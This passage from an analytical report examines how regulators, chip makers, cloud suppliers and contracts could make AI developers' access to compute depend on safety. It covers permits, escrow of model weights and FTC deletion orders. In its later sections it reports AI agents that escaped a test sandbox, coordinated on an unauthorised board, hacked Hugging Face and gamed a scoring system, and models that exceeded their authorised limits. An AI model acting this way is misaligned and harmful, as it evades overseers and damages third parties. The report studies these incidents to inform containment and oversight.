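The same package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Neither would make access depend on the safety of a buyer's models.

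The Chip Security Act would let the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster's original plan, described in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, would also have had regulators write rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a separate bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. Such a bill could provide the technical basis for conditional access, but model-safety requirements would still have to be added to the licence.

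### Tampering

A determined owner who has the chip in hand may be able to defeat its controls. Petrie acknowledged that his firmware version was vulnerable to physical attacks, though he thought these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The sealed enclosures are supposed to withstand even a hostile government, but nobody has shown that they can at scale.

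The risk of tampering depends on who owns the chips. A smuggler has already broken the law and loses little by breaking a seal. A well-known developer has offices, staff who might report the tampering, and other permissions to lose, and it would struggle to explain 100,000 broken seals to an inspector. For domestic developers, a control that reveals tampering may therefore be good enough even if it can't prevent it.

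### Abuse by whoever holds the key

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how quickly a government can act on disputed evidence. If chips were licensed, it could act just by declining to sign the next permit. Foreign buyers have more reason to worry, because an American authority could use their chips as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would try to use them.

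The CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks aren't a back door, because the software would have no hidden functions and the chip's owner would control it. That is a fair defence of tracking but not of permits, which are meant to let someone other than the owner limit the chip.

Permits need different protections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests open-source designs that any buyer can inspect, and rules that only a group of states could change. If five bodies each held a key and a permit needed three signatures, no single body could stop a developer, but any three could by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would let one hostile body shut down every cluster, while requiring only one would let a friendly body keep an unsafe developer running.

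The proposal also describes "irrevocably allowed workloads", which the rules could never block. A government could place small jobs in this category, so that a dispute over frontier training wouldn't affect a university or a hospital. Sastry and colleagues similarly recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls and providing procedural protections for those the controls affect. The fixed deadlines and written criteria in the FRONTIER Act would work here too, if the law required the authority to sign once a developer had met the criteria.

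### Outages

If the authority loses its private key, suffers a cyberattack or falls behind on renewals, compliant developers' chips will slow down too. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips waste $4.8 million a day, not counting harm to customers.

The authority can prepare for outages by renewing permits early. If it issues 90-day permits every 30 days, each chip always has at least 60 days left and will keep working through an outage of up to two months. But a developer that fails a safety test can also keep using its chips for at least 60 days. In that time Northmoor could complete 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two thirds of its whole run. With 14-day permits renewed weekly, the developer could use its chips for only one to two weeks, but the authority would have only a week to recover from a breakdown. Backup signers in separate places would let the authority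 use short permits more safely.

### Chips without permits

Any new requirement would not cover the millions of chips already in use. A firmware update could add permits to some of them, but owners would have little reason to install it unless they needed the manufacturer's support or future chips.

Supporters can reply that old chips would soon account for a small share of the total. If the computing power in use doubles every year and nobody retires a chip, those sold before the requirement would provide a quarter of it after two years and an eighth after three. But an eighth of the world's AI computing power could still train many frontier models. Developers could also buy chips from countries that don't require permits, and strict American rules would give those countries' manufacturers more customers.

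## Conditions set by cloud suppliers and by developers themselves

A cloud supplier needs no special hardware to shut off the chips it rents out, and no government order if its contract allows the shutoff. Developers also impose conditions on themselves when they promise not to train or release a model until it is safe enough. In either case, a private company decides whether to enforce the condition, and it usually has a financial interest in the outcome.

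### The SpaceX–Anthropic contract

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had used it to train its Grok models. Anthropic badly needed the chips. It had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

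Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, observed that Musk would presumably decide for himself what counted as harm. Fortune (2026) noted that the condition was absent from the companies' press release, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract.

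SpaceX described the contract in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 20 May. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees at first, for a total of nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But eight days later Musk said SpaceX had not committed to a long-term lease, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*.

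| | SpaceX's prospectus | Musk's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Through May 2029 | 180 days, possibly longer |
| Exit | Either side, on 90 days' notice | Either side, on 90 days' notice after the 180 days |
| Grounds for taking the chips back | None needed | A shortage of compute, or harm to humanity |

SpaceX soon amended the prospectus to add that neither side could give notice during the first three months, according to Stocktwits (*Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the earliest possible exit. The prospectus is the better evidence because investors can sue SpaceX over false statements in it, but outsiders can't check it against the contract. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US securities regulator it didn't have to file the agreements, partly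 because either side could leave so easily.

SpaceX can withdraw the chips over a safety problem without a harm clause, since it can end the contract for any reason with 90 days' notice. But 90 days is a long time in an emergency, because a developer could finish training a new frontier model before the supplier switched anything off. The contract covered about 325,000 chips by June. If they ran at the speed assumed for Northmoor's chips, they could complete about 10<sup>27</sup> operations during the notice period, and could finish Northmoor's entire planned run in 27 days.

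The deal has since grown. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029. It expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, probably in December. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another, so the earliest they could exit is between April and June 2027. Anthropic kept these terms when it amended the prospectus on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

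The amendments moved the first date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027. If Anthropic's models had caused serious harm in November, SpaceX could not yet have used the 90-day exit, unless the unpublished contract has a separate term for this. A customer that spends $3.1 billion a month has good reason to want a longer guarantee, but it weakens any safety condition that relies on the supplier's freedom to leave.

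Reportedly, neither company had given notice by late November. An unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that the contract would end by mid-2027. Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, more than 30 times what Colossus 1 provided. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that this was not an order.

SpaceX would now give up a lot of revenue by withdrawing. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. In June SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to another customer because compute was so scarce. If that is still true, withdrawing would cost SpaceX little and hurt Anthropic badly, so its threat to withdraw is credible. If chips become plentiful, SpaceX would struggle to replace Anthropic,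 while Anthropic could find another supplier.

Anthropic has also spread its risk across several suppliers. It has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, and SpaceX accounts for about a fifth of that if the total includes the SpaceX contracts. The agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it. Those suppliers could enforce a safety requirement only if failing to meet it were a serious breach under the contract.

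### What a cloud supplier can see and do

A government could give suppliers a more formal role. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them to banks, which must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them. It proposes that suppliers secure their data centres, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers report, and restrict access for those who break the rules.

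Suppliers already collect much of the necessary information for billing. If Northmoor rents 100,000 chips for 29 days, the supplier bills it for about 70 million chip-hours and can calculate from the chips' speed that Northmoor used about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues judge that suppliers could also tell a large training run from a model answering users' requests, because the two use the hardware differently.

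| Question | Can the supplier answer it without seeing the customer's code or data? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, with careful identity checks |
| Is it training a large model or serving one? | Probably, for large jobs |
| How much compute has it used? | Yes |
| Which data did it train on? | No |
| Did it run a required safety test? | No |

A supplier acting alone could therefore enforce Northmoor's limit on operations, but it could not tell whether Northmoor's safeguards had passed the cyberattack tests. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing" might eventually help. This technique lets a customer prove certain facts about a job without revealing its code or data to the supplier.

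Suppliers are similarly limited when they enforce a rule. They can easily close an account, but without seeing the customer's code or data they can't shut down one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running. Heim and colleagues also describe milder measures, such as reducing the customer's compute or withholding a large allocation until the customer shows it has the necessary approval. The second resembles the tranches in Northmoor's terms.

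A developer might evade the rules by splitting a training run among several suppliers, none of which would see all of it. Heim and colleagues would require suppliers to report in a standard form so that somebody could add up their figures. They also consider international adoption essential, because a developer could move to a country with weaker rules. The US government had begun building such a system, with identity checks for foreign customers, under the now-repealed Executive Order 14110.

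### Suppliers that are also investors or rivals

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, competitors and customers as well as suppliers. A supplier that has invested in a developer loses money if it cuts the developer off, so it may overlook a breach, while one that competes with the developer may gain from the breach and exaggerate it. Banks, by contrast, rarely compete with the customers they report.

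SpaceX has reasons both to reclaim compute from Anthropic and to overlook safety problems. Its AI division was falling behind Anthropic, as the division's president told employees in November, and a vague right to reclaim compute could help it slow a competitor. But IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports that in August Musk temporarily renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Renting out compute was earning SpaceX far more than Grok was, so for the moment it has more to lose by cutting Anthropic off than by overlooking a safety problem.

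Suppliers sometimes report a developer's safety problems despite conflicting interests. In June, Amazon reported the Fable jailbreak to officials even though it had invested heavily in Anthropic. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was acting out of concern for the public. Its report still led to a shutdown within about a day.

The problem is worse when a company supplies its own computing power, as Google does when it trains models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues insist that the rules should cover such internal use, but Google's cloud business would then have to cut off Google's own researchers if they broke the rules. A supplier in that position can count computing operations, but someone else should check the count and decide whether to act on it.

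Heim and colleagues recommend keeping verification separate from enforcement, which would reduce the conflict. The supplier would report how much compute the customer had used, an independent evaluator would judge the model, and a regulator or tribunal would decide whether to withdraw access. The supplier would then close the account on a written instruction. Musk's proposed condition instead leaves the definition of harm, the finding of harm and the penalty to one person, who also owns a rival developer.

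### Rules that developers set for themselves

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

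The argument for the change is that if one careful company paused, less careful ones might take the lead. Anthropic would then lose influence over the technology, and the public might be no safer. The argument is serious, but it is strongest when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead binds the company only when it has the least to lose by pausing.

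OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 contains a similar exception. The company may loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the decision. ARI's complaint that all three leading developers had retreated from or worked around their commitments also supports the view that companies relax their own rules under competition.

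OpenAI's behaviour in the summer and autumn of 2026 is the best evidence against that view. After a series of incidents in which its agents acted outside their permitted limits, it stopped or delayed work several times:

| Announced or reported | What OpenAI stopped | When it could restart |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work on its unreleased Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls | Once the work met the controls |
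| 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| 18 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Late September | Other training, testing and use involving tools, such as web browsers, for its most capable models | Once OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards |
| 28 September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date reported |

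The first of these followed from the rule on safeguards during development in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). The written rule took effect before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous, although OpenAI could have delayed the finding.

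GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in OpenAI's internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a planned launch while its competitors kept releasing models.

Still, these cases don't show that a company would keep a promise when doing so would badly hurt its business. Most of the August pauses ended within weeks. By November Gray Swan was publishing results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving its predecessor had evidently not delayed OpenAI for long. OpenAI also would have had good business reasons to stop even without a written safety policy, because the incidents were public and embarrassing and agents that escape their limits endanger its own systems.

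The terms for restarting were also weak. According to AP, the September condition was that OpenAI would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. This condition included no test, deadline or outside judge. OpenAI may have applied a strict standard internally, but nobody outside the company could have established a breach. OpenAI has since added a safety review between stages of training, which at least gives its staff something specific to check.

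A company seems most likely to follow its own rules when the danger is visible and partly threatens the company itself, and when following them requires only a short delay. Anthropic's old pledge was much harder to keep because it could have required a pause of unknown length while competitors continued.

### Giving someone else the power to enforce

A company can release itself from a promise it has made only to itself. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by penalising large developers that ignore their published safety frameworks. But a developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

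A contract with a third party is harder to change because both sides have to agree. Northmoor could promise its cloud supplier that it would get a passing safety report by 1 June, and let the supplier close the cluster if Northmoor missed the deadline. The promise would bind Northmoor even if its managers changed their minds in May. However, the supplier could waive the requirement in return for higher rent. To prevent this, the contract could require an independent body's consent for any change to the safety terms, and give that body the right to sue.

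The undertakings that OpenAI gave to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 come closer to this arrangement. OpenAI began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise what charities do with their assets. When it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, both officials could have gone to court to oppose the plan. They let it proceed after OpenAI accepted several conditions:

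- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission and not its shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company.

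OpenAI can't drop these conditions by publishing a new policy. The attorneys general, who have no stake in its revenue, can sue if it breaks them. But the conditions mostly settle who makes safety decisions and leave open how safe a model has to be. Nearly all of the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board in 2025, which made them less likely to overrule the company. The attorneys general had the most leverage before the restructuring, which OpenAI wanted and they could hold up. Now they would have to sue after a breach, and a court would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors had relied on.

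Evaluators who work inside a company can discover breaches that an attorney general would never hear about. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk-assessment staff have. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted outsiders to know nearly as much about its systems as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without approval, although Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that carries out narrower reviews, however, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

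Redaction still limited what METR could publish the following month, when it reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speed-up is a possible sign that models could soon improve themselves with little human help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. For this report, it had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October.

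METR could disclose the redactions and list the evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss, so readers at least know that the evidence is missing. This improves on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on confidential information. But METR can only publish what it finds and has no power to stop a model. Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and could presumably end it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though those examiners work for an agency that can fine the bank or close it.

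The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is weaker than any of these, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to supervise it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026).

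| Arrangement | Who can respond to a breach | What they can do | Can the developer change the terms alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The public and the White House | Criticise the company | Yes, by leaving |
| Published safety policy | California's attorney general, for large developers | Seek up to $1 million a violation | Yes, if it publishes the change |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR | Publish findings, subject to redaction | Probably, by ending access |
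| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings | Two attorneys general | Sue | No |
| Safety term in a compute contract | The supplier | Cut off compute | No, but the supplier may agree to a change |

The accord may still make it more embarrassing for a company to refuse outside scrutiny. Anthropic cited it when announcing METR's access, although Dario Amodei had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing. OpenAI had made the same promise. The accord would matter more if it brought in companies that had promised nothing on their own. It could also gain legal force if the government wrote its terms into federal contracts for AI, since a developer that dismissed its auditor could then lose those sales.

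## What a developer keeps after access ends

What a developer keeps after access ends depends mostly on the kind of access it loses. A regulator, cloud supplier or court can stop a developer only from doing things that still depend on somebody else. Northmoor needed its supplier's chips to keep training, but it could copy the weights it already had onto a few disks.

| What the grantor withdraws | What stops | What remains | What the grantor can recover |
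|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, during a training run | Training on those chips | Partly trained model, data, code, research findings | Unused compute |
| A hosted model, from the public | Sales and public use | Weights, past revenue, usage records, many of the customers | Public access, within hours |
| Internal use of a model | Any use that an inspector can detect | Weights, and whatever the model has already helped to make | Little, without control of the weights or chips |
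| Published weights | New downloads from cooperative websites | Every copy that somebody has already downloaded | Almost nothing |

### Compute cut off during a training run

Developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A developer that loses its chips likewise loses only the work since its last save and can resume wherever it finds more compute. When its approval lapsed in July, Northmoor still needed 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to finish training. It could finish on 20,000 similar chips from another supplier in about 290 days instead of 58. The approval had barred Northmoor from training on other compute, so the drafter should make that ban outlast the approval.

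Northmoor could also use the checkpoint as it is. Each further operation usually improves a model less than the one before, so a model with a third of its planned training may have much more than a third of the finished model's value. If the only checkpoints are on the supplier's disks, closing the account also cuts off access to them, but a developer that expects to lose access will copy them elsewhere first. Nobody can take back what the developer's researchers learned about which data and methods worked.

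### A hosted model withdrawn from the public

Anthropic took Fable offline within hours and restored it 19 days later. Because it had kept the weights, the disputed suspension was easy to reverse. If a withdrawal is justified, though, keeping the weights leaves a dangerous model intact, and someone can still steal it.

The developer keeps the money customers have paid and may keep records of their requests. Those records show where the model fails and which jailbreaks work, so they can help the developer improve its next model. Many customers will move to another of the developer's products.

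Revenue is the easiest of these to recover if the terms provide for it. Customers' payments could go into an account that the developer can't withdraw from until it meets the requirement. In the earlier compliance example, the developer complied once its retained value fell from $1 billion to below $333 million. If $700 million of that had been revenue from the conditional period, withholding it would have been enough to make the developer comply. This works like a performance bond that grows with sales, and the developer doesn't have to raise the money first. A startup might still fail because it couldn't use its own revenue to pay for compute.

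### A model still used inside the company

A company that is barred from selling a model can still use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for a successor, unless the terms also restrict internal use. For a developer competing to build better models, this internal use may be worth more than the lost sales.

A developer could still use its model internally after the training cluster was closed. Sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in two servers, have just enough memory for 2 terabytes of weights. They would run the model too slowly to serve millions of customers but fast enough for a small research team. Because internal use involves no customers who could notice a breach, the grantor would have to rely on access logs, staff willing to report it, or evaluators working inside the company.

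### Published weights

A downloaded model is a set of files that works without contacting the developer, and every copy works as well as the original. Nobody has a full list of who holds copies. A government can order websites to take the files down, which stops casual downloads but doesn't remove copies on private disks or in countries that ignore the order. People also compress the weights or train them further, so a search for exact copies will miss many versions.

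Deletion requests wouldn't remove a model from circulation even if almost everyone complied. If 10,000 people download a model and 99.9% of them delete it on request, ten people still have it, and any of them can post it again. A government could still restrict the large amounts of compute needed to serve the model to millions of people, but a criminal group may need only two servers.

### Distillation

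Withdrawing a hosted model may also come too late if someone has already distilled it by training another model on its answers. The second model has its own weights, so switching off or deleting the first has no effect on it, and whoever trained it may have left out the safeguards. Distilled models often fall short of the original, especially on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover.

The developer is in the best position to do this. Producing a token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. If Northmoor's model uses 200 billion weights per token, the cluster could produce 10 million tokens a second, or about 860 billion a day, even at a tenth of its training speed. A developer that expected to lose its approval could spend its last day of access building a large training set for a successor model.

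Limits on customer queries can slow outsiders who want to train on a restricted model's outputs, but the terms must also cover later models built by the developer itself. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a later model was trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, which could miss a successor that used a small but well-chosen set of them. A rule covering any use of those outputs would cover too much. If the first model had helped to filter data or write code for everything the company built afterwards, one failed test could restrict its whole range of products.

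### Orders to delete a trained model

The closest existing measure to clawing back a trained model is an order to destroy it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has obtained several such orders.

An early order to destroy AI models concerned Everalbum, whose photo-storage app was called Ever. The FTC alleged that in 2018 the company suggested it would apply face recognition only if users opted in, but left the feature on by default for most users until April 2019, according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*. Everalbum had also used people's photos to train face-recognition models that it sold to businesses. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, and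 required it to confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so. The FTC could demand records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. The order would last 20 years.

By the time the FTC's order became final in May 2021, the company had closed the Ever app and renamed its business Paravision. It had also released a replacement model in September 2020 that it said used no data from Ever. The company paid no fine. In its compliance report a year later, Paravision covered the deletions in one sentence that referred to its earlier sworn statements. It also called its technology one of the highest ranked in the world. The FTC published the report because a privacy group had asked it to, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

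Paravision's *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service* credits the company's accuracy to its skill in machine learning rather than to users' photos. The claim is self-serving, but the company's continued high ranking gives it some support. The FTC's order seems to have destroyed models the company had already replaced, and it left Paravision's know-how intact. The order was still stricter than earlier settlements with Google and Facebook, which one FTC commissioner criticised for letting them keep algorithms improved with improperly obtained data.

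Another case concerned Kurbo, a weight-management app that WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) marketed to children as young as eight. WW and Kurbo Inc. had collected children's data without their parents' permission. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. The FTC announced that a court approved the order on 3 March 2022. These companies also had 90 days to destroy the affected models and swear they had done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The announcements don't name any models, so it is hard to tell how much the companies lost.

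The case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, more closely resembles a failed safety requirement. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor monitored its errors afterwards.

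The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the photos and any models derived from them and, again, to confirm this in a sworn statement. Within 60 days it also had to tell other companies that had received the photos or models, but not government agencies, to delete them and confirm in writing that they had. Rite Aid was bankrupt, but the order classed the case as an exercise of regulatory power, so the automatic stay didn't block it. The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* adopted the terms on 5 March 2024, more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system.

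A company can be asked to delete data even when nobody has accused it of wrongdoing, sometimes years after it received the data. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company. Twelve years later, in April 2026, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and it says it also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

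All these orders depend mainly on the company's word. An inspector can watch somebody erase a disk but can't prove that no other copy exists. The threat of a perjury charge helps, because hiding a copy usually requires several people to keep quiet, and any of them might talk. It helps less when a secret copy could be worth billions of dollars.

Deletion is also a smaller loss than one might expect if the developer can train the model again. Repeating Northmoor's 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 29 days and cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Northmoor could also skip the failed experiments that came before the first training run. A deletion order therefore needs a ban on retraining, comparable to Rite Aid's five-year ban on using face recognition.

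### Escrow and sealed checkpoints

Deleting a model because it failed a test is harsh, since the test may be wrong. In the earlier example of test errors, a third of the models that failed were safe. The grantor could instead take the model away without destroying it by using escrow, in which a neutral custodian holds something until one side meets agreed terms.

For Northmoor, it could work as follows:

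1. The cluster encrypts each checkpoint before saving it. Northmoor and the custodian each hold part of the key, and neither can open the file alone.
2. The custodian records a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint, so that everyone can later confirm which model the evaluator tested.
3. The evaluator tests the model on machines that the custodian controls. Customers use it through the same machines.
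4. If the model passes, the custodian releases its part of the key or continues to run the model for Northmoor.
5. If it fails, the checkpoint stays sealed while Northmoor works on the safeguards.

Northmoor could reopen the July checkpoint if its repaired safeguards passed in August, and so avoid repeating 29 days of training. A regulator would probably also find it easier to seal a model than to order its destruction, which makes sealing the more believable threat.

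The arrangement has to start before training. One unencrypted copy made in the first week would defeat it for that checkpoint, and Northmoor's own engineers normally work with unencrypted weights. Keeping those weights from them would require hardware such as the guarantee processors described earlier, or a custodian that runs the whole cluster. Researchers would have to ask for access they now have by default. The custodian would also be an obvious target for thieves and for governments that wanted the model. Dividing the custodian's part of the key among several organisations would reduce this risk, but losing too many of the pieces would make the model permanently inaccessible.

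A developer can quarantine a model's weights on its own, as OpenAI did in July 2026 with a model that had been involved in a serious security incident. OpenAI still controlled access to the weights, so the quarantine protected the public only as long as the company chose to keep it in place.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but their agents reached the internet, communicated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and some private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the break-in came mainly from a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

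METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, wrote the report. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), said in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had used the board. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

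Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several early warnings. One of its teams saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious those signs were. They fixed some of the flaws and let testing resume. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. The outside investigators couldn't check this part of the history because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

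Terms attached to release would not have affected that research model, because it had no planned release for officials to refuse. Officials had spent late June and early July deciding who could use GPT-5.6, but the research model posed the greater danger. A later withdrawal could not undo the damage either, because agents had already copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset.

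The incident also exposes a gap in Northmoor's terms, which require a cyberattack test by 1 June but no prior check that the test is contained. The March security audit, which covers whether people can get the weights out, should also cover whether the model can get out of the test environment. The approval should require live monitoring by someone with the authority to stop the test.

These precautions may be fairly easy to adopt. OpenAI hadn't applied many of its customer-facing safeguards to the test, and later found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company also believes its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, though it improved that monitoring after learning what had happened. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity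 unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so permission to continue lapses by default.

### Which access can come first

A grantor can safely give access before the developer meets a safety requirement if revoking access later would still prevent most of the harm. Requirements that guard against theft, escape or publication must be met before access is given, because any of those three events can do permanent damage within a day.

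| Access | Requirements to meet beforehand | Requirements that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A tranche of training compute | Secure weights, a contained model, live monitoring | Tests of the new checkpoint, before the next tranche |
| Internal use | The same, plus limits on training successors with the outputs | Longer safety research and regular reviews |
| Hosting for a limited group of customers | Tests for help with catastrophic attacks, limits on distillation | Tests for smaller and more visible harms |
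| Publication of weights | Every safety requirement | Only duties such as reporting, which don't depend on a recall |

Tests for catastrophic misuse should come before the model is hosted, because one successful attack could do enormous harm before anyone withdrew it. Requirements about common mistakes, such as poor medical advice, can wait because early users will reveal many of these mistakes and the developer can correct the model or switch it off. The grantor should still set a low limit on the number of customers so that withdrawing the model remains practical.

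A developer that wants to publish its weights could host the model first and see how people use it while access can still be withdrawn. Hosting wouldn't show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so before publication evaluators would have to remove the safeguards themselves, train the model further for dangerous tasks, and test the result.
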